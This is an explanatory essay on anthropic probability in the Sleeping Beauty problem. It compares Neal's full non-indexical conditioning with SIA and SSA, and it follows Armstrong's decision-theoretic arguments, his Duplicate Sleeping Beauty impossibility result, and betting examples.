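The assumption doesn't have to concern human brains either. Barlow suggests that some quibbles about the experiment disappear if its subjects are AI systems that can make Bayesian inferences as well as the most able humans. The researchers could place identical systems in virtual cells, control what each one observes and erase memories completely. In online discussion, Neal has resisted replacing Beauty with a program, because an answer that depends on the replacement does not solve the usual problem. He wrote that people should settle the usual problem first, but allowed that something stranger might happen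 in more fantastic versions.

That order of work is reasonable, but it limits FNC's scope. Neal presented FNC as more general than SSA and SIA because it needs no reference class. If exact copies are excluded, FNC applies to fewer cases than SIA, which gives the same answers for ordinary observers and remains stable when identical copies see random bits.

Neal's own examples also make it hard to exclude copies. If the Prince's two awakenings are exactly alike except for whether Beauty is awake, FNC keeps his probability of Heads at 1/2 when he sees her awake, because someone with his memories sees her awake however the coin lands. But Neal's reason for the Prince's answer of 1/3 was that Heads halves his chance of finding her awake. That reason involves no details like flies or heart rates, and it seems just as good when the days are otherwise identical.

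Neal also reasons about a duplicate in his treatment of Newcomb's Problem. In this puzzle, a very reliable predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box only if he expects you to take that box alone and leave another containing $1,000. Neal calls this an extreme fantastic assumption. He argues that the predictor would have to simulate you so accurately that the simulation would be conscious, and that you could not tell whether you were the simulation. He concludes from this that you should take only the closed box. So he is willing to draw conclusions from the existence of a duplicate, and his argument depends on your not knowing which of the two you are, which is the kind of information that FNC leaves out.

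### Universes that contain every observation

Copies can also occur without anyone stipulating them, if the universe is large enough. Dorr and Arntzenius (2016), in *Self-locating Priors and Cosmological Measures*, describe two theories of a vast but finite universe. The first gives a physical constant the value 34.31, and the second gives it 34.59. Many observers measure the constant with imperfect equipment. About 1 in 20 of them will get the reading 34.31 if the first theory is true, and about 1 in 1,000 if the second is. You measure it and get 34.31, which seems to favour the first theory by 50 to 1.

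Under FNC, the strength of this evidence depends on how many people share your memories. Suppose that, before the measurement, you expect m such people under either theory, and that the actual number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare independent events. The chance that at least one of them gets your reading is 1 − exp(−m/20) on the first theory and 1 − exp(−m/1000) on the second. The ratio of the first chance to the second is about 50 when m is tiny, about 10 when m is 100, and about 1.6 when m is 1,000. When m is 10,000, the ratio is almost exactly 1, so the measurement gives you almost no evidence for either theory over the other.

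Dorr and Arntzenius call the result a disastrous scepticism, and they reject Neal's policy of ignoring universes of this size as "patently unreasonable". Neal has defended his position online by comparing himself to physicists in 1850, who probably knew of unsolved puzzles about light but rightly expected that solving them would not change their calculations of when a bridge would collapse. He likewise expects any repair to FNC for enormous universes to leave the answer to Sleeping Beauty unchanged.

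The comparison is less reassuring because FNC, like SIA, favours large universes until duplicates become likely. It therefore raises your credence in the theories it cannot distinguish between, unless you rule them out from the start.

Dorr and Arntzenius consider one last way to rely only on non-indexical evidence. If your evidence included the exact value of some continuous quantity, perhaps one describing your mental state, then even an infinite population might not contain a second person with the same evidence. But they doubt that beings like us could match our beliefs to the exact value of a continuous quantity. The proposal also requires a way to condition on events of probability zero, which raises problems much like the ones about self-location it was supposed to avoid.

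A supporter of FNC has suggested online that the difficulty need not affect decisions. You could weight each payoff by the number of people who have the same memories and the same reading as you. The expected number is m/20 on the first theory and m/1000 on the second, so the ratio is 50 to 1 for every m. You would then bet on the first theory as confidently as anyone else, even though FNC had barely changed your probability for it. Neal replied that it seemed odd for morality to have anything to do with probability, "but maybe it does".

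## Duplicate Sleeping Beauty and Armstrong's wider case about anthropic probability

Armstrong had long held that an agent's values matter in these puzzles. He set out Anthropic Decision Theory (ADT) in a series of LessWrong posts in 2011 and revised it in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (2017). ADT is about what Beauty should do, not what she should believe about the coin, and it selects one action for all the copies whose decisions are linked to hers. Suppose she can buy a ticket at each waking that pays $1 if the coin landed Tails. She will make the same choice twice after Tails and once after Heads. If she cares about her total winnings, the ticket is worth up to 67 cents to her. If she cares about the average per waking, it is worth up to 50 cents. A thirder and a halfer would pay these same prices, respectively, but here the difference comes from Beauty's goals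 rather than her beliefs about the coin.

### Trouble for every theory

In *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* (June 2018), Armstrong tried to show that probability breaks down for copies whichever theory one uses. It includes the problem with FNC to which he devoted a separate post seven months later. In his example, someone tosses a coin and makes many more identical copies of you on Tails than on Heads. Under FNC, the copies' random experiences then move your odds towards Tails, as the random bits do in the later post.

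SIA handles that example but fails in another. There is one of you, and someone tosses a coin. On Tails they duplicate you immediately, and on Heads they duplicate you a minute later. During that minute there are two of you after Tails and one after Heads, so SIA gives odds of 2 to 1 for Tails. After the minute there are two of you either way, and the odds return to even. You can foresee this shift even though you will learn nothing about the coin in the meantime.

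One commenter replied that SIA doesn't violate conservation of expected evidence here, because the principle makes an exception for people who expect to lose information. Someone about to be duplicated expects this, the commenter argued, since afterwards they won't know whether they are the original. Armstrong answered that the duplicates remember everything their predecessor knew, so they could reason from the predecessor's perspective. The commenter disagreed, because a duplicate can't be sure that it has a past self.

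Armstrong later gave a better answer. Suppose Beauty falls asleep in Room 1 and wakes in Room 1 or Room 2 at random, with no copying. She too loses track of where she is, but her probability for an unrelated coin toss doesn't change. So losing track of her location can't by itself explain SIA's shift in probability.

Armstrong objects that SSA lets you change the probability of a past event. Suppose, with illustrative numbers, that Heads creates one copy of you and Tails creates ten, and you know that you are the last one made so far. Under SSA, your chance of being that copy is 1 after Heads and 1/10 after Tails, so the odds are 10 to 1 for Heads. You also have a lever that will create 99 more copies if the coin landed Heads and do nothing if it landed Tails. If you pull it, that chance falls to 1/100 after Heads and stays at 1/10 after Tails, so the odds become 10 to 1 for Tails, even though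 the coin had already landed.

One commenter pointed out that the lever has no effect if the reference class excludes the later copies. That is true, but it makes the answer depend on the choice of class, which was Neal's objection to SSA. Another commenter saw no problem, because we change the probabilities of past events all the time. For example, when you decide to stretch your arm, you learn something about the earlier state of the world that led you to do it. The comparison is loose, though, because your decision to pull the lever needn't be connected to how the coin landed.

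### Three questions about frequencies

In 2018 Armstrong concluded that anthropic probability is not a coherent concept. He changed his mind in *Anthropic probabilities*, which he posted in January 2019, less than four hours after his post against FNC. He now thought that anthropic probabilities exist, but that people use the phrase for several different questions.

He imagined repeating the random-bits case many times, with a new small or large universe each time. Suppose there are 2,000 repetitions, a large universe holds ten copies and a small one holds one, and you have seen three bits. The expected counts are as follows.

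| What you count | In small universes | In large universes | Share in large universes | Theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of you | 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.909 | SIA |
| Universes with a version of you | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.500 | SSA |
| Universes with an exact copy of you | 125 | 737 | 0.855 | FNC |
| Exact copies of you | 125 | 1,250 | 0.909 | SIA |

FNC therefore answers the question of what share of the universes containing exact copies of you are large. This question has a correct answer at any given time, but fewer people count as exact copies of you after each bit, so the question is about a different group each time. Armstrong still called this a time inconsistency, but on his new view FNC correctly answers a series of different questions instead of giving conflicting answers to one.

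The other theories have weaknesses too. SIA's question has a similar problem when the number of copies changes, and SSA's depends on who counts as a version of you. Armstrong thought people argue so much about anthropic probability because none of these questions is both stable and close to what they intuitively mean by the term.

For decisions, Armstrong still relied on anthropic decision theory (ADT) to pick the relevant question. To raise average welfare, you need to know which universe you are in, and to raise total welfare, you need to know where most of the copies are. He added that exact copies are often the wrong group to consider, because someone slightly different from you may still make the same choice, while an exact copy may have interests opposed to yours.

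### A reference class that shrinks

In another post, *Anthropics* (2021), Armstrong attributed the change in the question FNC answers to a change in its reference class. SSA weights each hypothesis by the share of the reference class that has observed exactly what you have. If the class contains only people with exactly your experiences, that share is 1 in any world where such a person exists, and worlds without one are ruled out. This is the same as conditioning on that person's existence, so FNC is SSA with the narrowest possible class.

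The reference class shrinks whenever its members observe different things. Since SSA gives different answers for different classes, FNC's answers shift as you observe more. Neal could reply that your memories determine the class, so nobody chooses it. That addresses the charge of arbitrariness, which he had made against SSA, but FNC's answers still shift.

### Duplicate Sleeping Beauty

In 2026 Armstrong went further and argued, using a new version of Sleeping Beauty, that no theory of anthropic probability can have all the properties we want. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. On Heads, they wake her on Monday in Room 1. On Tails, they duplicate her, put one Beauty in Room 1 and the other in Room 2, and wake both on Monday. On Tuesday, every Beauty learns her room number. Every Beauty keeps all her memories and always knows what day it is.

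Armstrong calls a situation non-anthropic if no possible world contains more than one agent with your history. You may not know which world you are in, but you know which agent you would be in each. In such situations he requires what he calls simple Bayes, which means multiplying the prior probability of each world by the chance that it contains an agent with your history, and then normalising. The rule applies on Sunday, when there is only one Beauty. It doesn't apply on Monday, when the Tails world contains two Beauties with the same history, but it applies again on Tuesday, when those two have seen different numbers.

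*Simplifying the anthropic impossibility result* derives a contradiction from these two days alone. Let q be the probability Beauty assigns on Sunday to finding herself in Room 2.

- On Sunday, simple Bayes gives P(Heads) = 1/2.
- If she learns that she is in Room 1, P(Heads) is still 1/2, because a Beauty with that history exists for certain in both worlds.
- If she learns that she is in Room 2, P(Heads) is 0, because that room is empty after Heads.
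- She will see exactly one of the two numbers, so by the law of total probability P(Heads) = (1 − q) × 1/2 + q × 0 = (1 − q)/2.

The last line agrees with the first only if q is 0. But Beauty may well end up in Room 2, so q can't be 0.

Armstrong's original proof used the martingale condition and included a step about Monday. The simplified proof doesn't involve Monday, so no special treatment of Beauty's uncertainty on that day can rescue the conditions. It depends on the fact that she will see only one number. An outsider, by contrast, assigns probability 1 to "someone sees Room 1" and 1/2 to "someone sees Room 2". These can add up to more than 1 because both can happen, as with the random bits.

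### Where each theory fails

Armstrong worked out which condition SIA and SSA break. The table shows the probability of Heads at each stage. The two FNC rows are calculations added for this report.

| Theory | Sunday | Monday | Tuesday, Room 1 | Tuesday, Room 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
| SSA, halfer version | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0 |
| SIA over full histories | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |
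| FNC, copies identical on Monday | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| FNC, copies differ in many details on Monday | 1/2 | about 1/3 | 1/2 | 0 |

SIA satisfies simple Bayes on both days but violates the law of total probability between Sunday and Monday. The halfer version of SSA, whose reference class is the Beauties who currently exist, consistently keeps Sunday's probability of 1/2 and so violates simple Bayes on Tuesday. One can also apply SIA to complete histories, of which there are two after Tails and one after Heads. The probabilities are then consistent over time, but Beauty must assign Heads a probability of 1/3 on Sunday, before anyone tosses the fair coin.

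If the copies are identical on Monday, FNC keeps the probability of Heads at 1/2, as it does for identical awakenings in the original problem. On Tuesday the probability stays at 1/2 in Room 1 and falls to 0 in Room 2, so Beauty knows on Monday that her probability may fall but cannot rise. This failure occurs when each Beauty merely reads a number, whereas SIA fails earlier, when the researchers copy Beauty. Armstrong considers the later failure much worse, which is one of his reasons for preferring SIA despite its faults. If small details already distinguish the copies on Monday, FNC gives practically the same values as SIA and fails at the same stage.

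Simple Bayes is FNC, Neal's rule, limited to cases without duplicates. Under both, you update on the existence of an agent with your history. So Armstrong's result shows that even the uncontroversial part of FNC conflicts with the law of total probability if an agent can split in two and each resulting agent will see only its own future. But the result gives no reason to prefer SIA to FNC, since SIA also obeys simple Bayes.

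### Objections to simple Bayes

Several commenters denied that simple Bayes has much to do with Bayes' theorem. Beauty is certain to be in Room 1 after Heads and, one would think, has a 1/2 chance of being there after Tails. Bayes' theorem then gives Heads a probability of 2/3 when she learns that she is in Room 1. To get 1/2, Armstrong has to replace "I see Room 1" with "someone sees Room 1". One critic suggested renaming the rule, because the central question in the paradox has always been whether learning who you are gives you information about the coin.

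Two outsiders illustrate the disagreement. The first opens the door of Room 1, finds a Beauty there as expected, and keeps the probability of Heads at 1/2. A guide takes the second to a randomly chosen Beauty, who turns out to be in Room 1. This outcome was certain if the coin landed Heads and had a probability of 1/2 if it landed Tails, so the second outsider raises the probability of Heads to 2/3. Simple Bayes puts Beauty in the first outsider's position, while the critics put her in the second's.

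Armstrong accepted the critics' arithmetic but objected that their view makes Beauty's probability depend on an uncertainty she no longer has. He thinks that if she now knows she isn't the Beauty in Room 2, it shouldn't matter that she could have been, and it also shouldn't matter when she began to reason about copies. This requirement is reasonable, but it is a further principle about evidence, and halfers have independent grounds for rejecting it.

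Another commenter defended SIA by giving a probability of 1/8 to each possible combination of coin result, day and room. Two of these fall on Sunday, three on Monday and three on Tuesday. This is an ordinary probability distribution, so it can't break the laws of probability, and it yields SIA's values for each day. Armstrong asked what probability it gives, if it is Sunday, to Beauty observing Monday. That probability is zero, because no moment is both Sunday and Monday. The distribution only covers where Beauty may be now, so she can't use it to work out what she should expect to see next.

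The commenter accepted this limitation and doubted that there is any fact about which of two successors Beauty will become. That doubt is a coherent way to avoid the theorem, but it doesn't justify the shift under FNC between Monday and Tuesday, because each Monday Beauty has exactly one successor.

### Death and false memories

Armstrong attributes the contradiction specifically to duplication. Creating a different woman in Room 2 would not cause one, and neither would killing someone. One commenter challenged him with the case of Roulette Rory, who has a 75% chance of dying if a coin lands Heads and survives if it lands Tails. Rory gives Tails a probability of 1/2 beforehand and 4/5 if she survives, a seemingly similar predictable shift. The law of total probability still holds, because her chance of surviving is 5/8, and 5/8 of 4/5 is 1/2. The remaining 3/8 is her chance of dying, which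 happens only after Heads.

The same trick can make Duplicate Sleeping Beauty consistent. Suppose that on Heads the researchers also make a second Beauty but delete her before she wakes. On Sunday, Beauty can give probability 1/2 to seeing Room 1, 1/4 to seeing Room 2 and 1/4 to being the deleted copy. When she wakes, she learns that she isn't the deleted copy, and ordinary conditioning lowers her probability of Heads from 1/2 to 1/3.

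One commenter thought that a copy who never observes anything can't matter, so the two versions of the experiment must have the same answer. Armstrong said he agreed with this about 75%, and counts it as a strong argument for SIA. But he regards the version with the deleted copy as a different problem, so solving it doesn't remove the original contradiction.

A false-memory case is harder for him because it produces a similar clash with only one Beauty. Researchers toss a coin. On Heads, they ask her how confident she is of Heads, and she answers. On Tails, they give her a false memory of hearing that question and answering it. In both cases they then ask, "Are you sure?" If Beauty remembers hearing the first question but has not yet answered it, the coin must have landed Heads, so she is certain of Heads. If she keeps that certainty at the second question, she gives Tails probability zero.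 But she would have the same memories then if the coin had landed Tails, so Tails must still be possible.

Armstrong agreed that the argument seemed right. He replied that he considers false memories a kind of anthropic situation, because you don't know exactly who you are. This stretches his definition, under which a situation is non-anthropic whenever no world contains two agents with the same history. The case suggests that the problem can arise even without duplication, whenever you can't tell from your memories which past you had.

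### The two bets

If some law has to fail, betting may show which failure loses less money. A commenter on *Simplifying the anthropic impossibility result* offered an example in which obeying the martingale condition loses money. Beauty gives Heads a probability of 1/2 on both Sunday and Monday, and all her copies share one bank account. On Sunday, a bookmaker offers a bet that costs her $6 on Heads and pays her $7 on Tails. She expects to gain 50 cents, so she accepts.

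On Monday, the bookmaker, whom the researchers have duplicated along with Beauty, offers each Beauty a bet that pays $5 on Heads and costs $4 on Tails. At 1/2 this also looks like a gain of 50 cents. But after Tails both copies take the bet:

- Heads: −6 + 5 = −1
- Tails: +7 − 4 − 4 = −1

The account loses a dollar either way. A Beauty who lowers her credence in Heads to 1/3 on Monday avoids that loss, because she expects to lose a dollar on the second bet and refuses it.

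The argument assumes causal decision theory, under which each Beauty considers only what her own bet will cause. If she knows that her copy will decide as she does, she can keep the probability of Heads at 1/2 and count both Monday bets. The offer is then worth (1/2 × 5) − (1/2 × 8), or −$1.50, so she refuses.

However, she must not make both corrections. Suppose the Monday bet pays $3 on Heads and costs each copy $1 on Tails. Accepting it earns an average of 50 cents per experiment. But a Beauty who gives Heads a probability of 1/3 and also counts both copies' losses calculates (1/3 × 3) − (2/3 × 2), or about −33 cents, and wrongly refuses the bet.

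The same correction works for FNC, as a commenter on *Paradoxes in all anthropic probabilities* had suggested in 2018. An agent who follows FNC can decide for all its exact copies and count what each of them wins or loses. In the random-bits case with ten copies, this agent would value a ticket on the large universe at 91 cents before any bits appeared, so it would not sell the ticket for 50 cents. After three bits, the FNC odds for the large universe are 5.895 to 1, and if that universe contains an exact copy of the agent, it contains 1.696 of them on average. The product is 10, the same as before the first bit, so the agent still values the ticket at 91 cents even though its probability for the large universe shifts predictably.

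Armstrong agreed with the commenter about the two bets and returned to his older view that decision theory is more fundamental than probability theory. He treats a probability as the number an agent should report to minimise a penalty for error, such as the squared distance from the truth. Suppose each copy of Beauty awake on Monday reports a probability h for Heads. The penalty per copy is (1 − h)^2 after Heads and h^2 after Tails. The expected total over all copies is (1 − h)^2/2 + h^2, and Beauty minimises it by reporting 1/3. If she averages the penalties within each world instead, her best report is 1/2.
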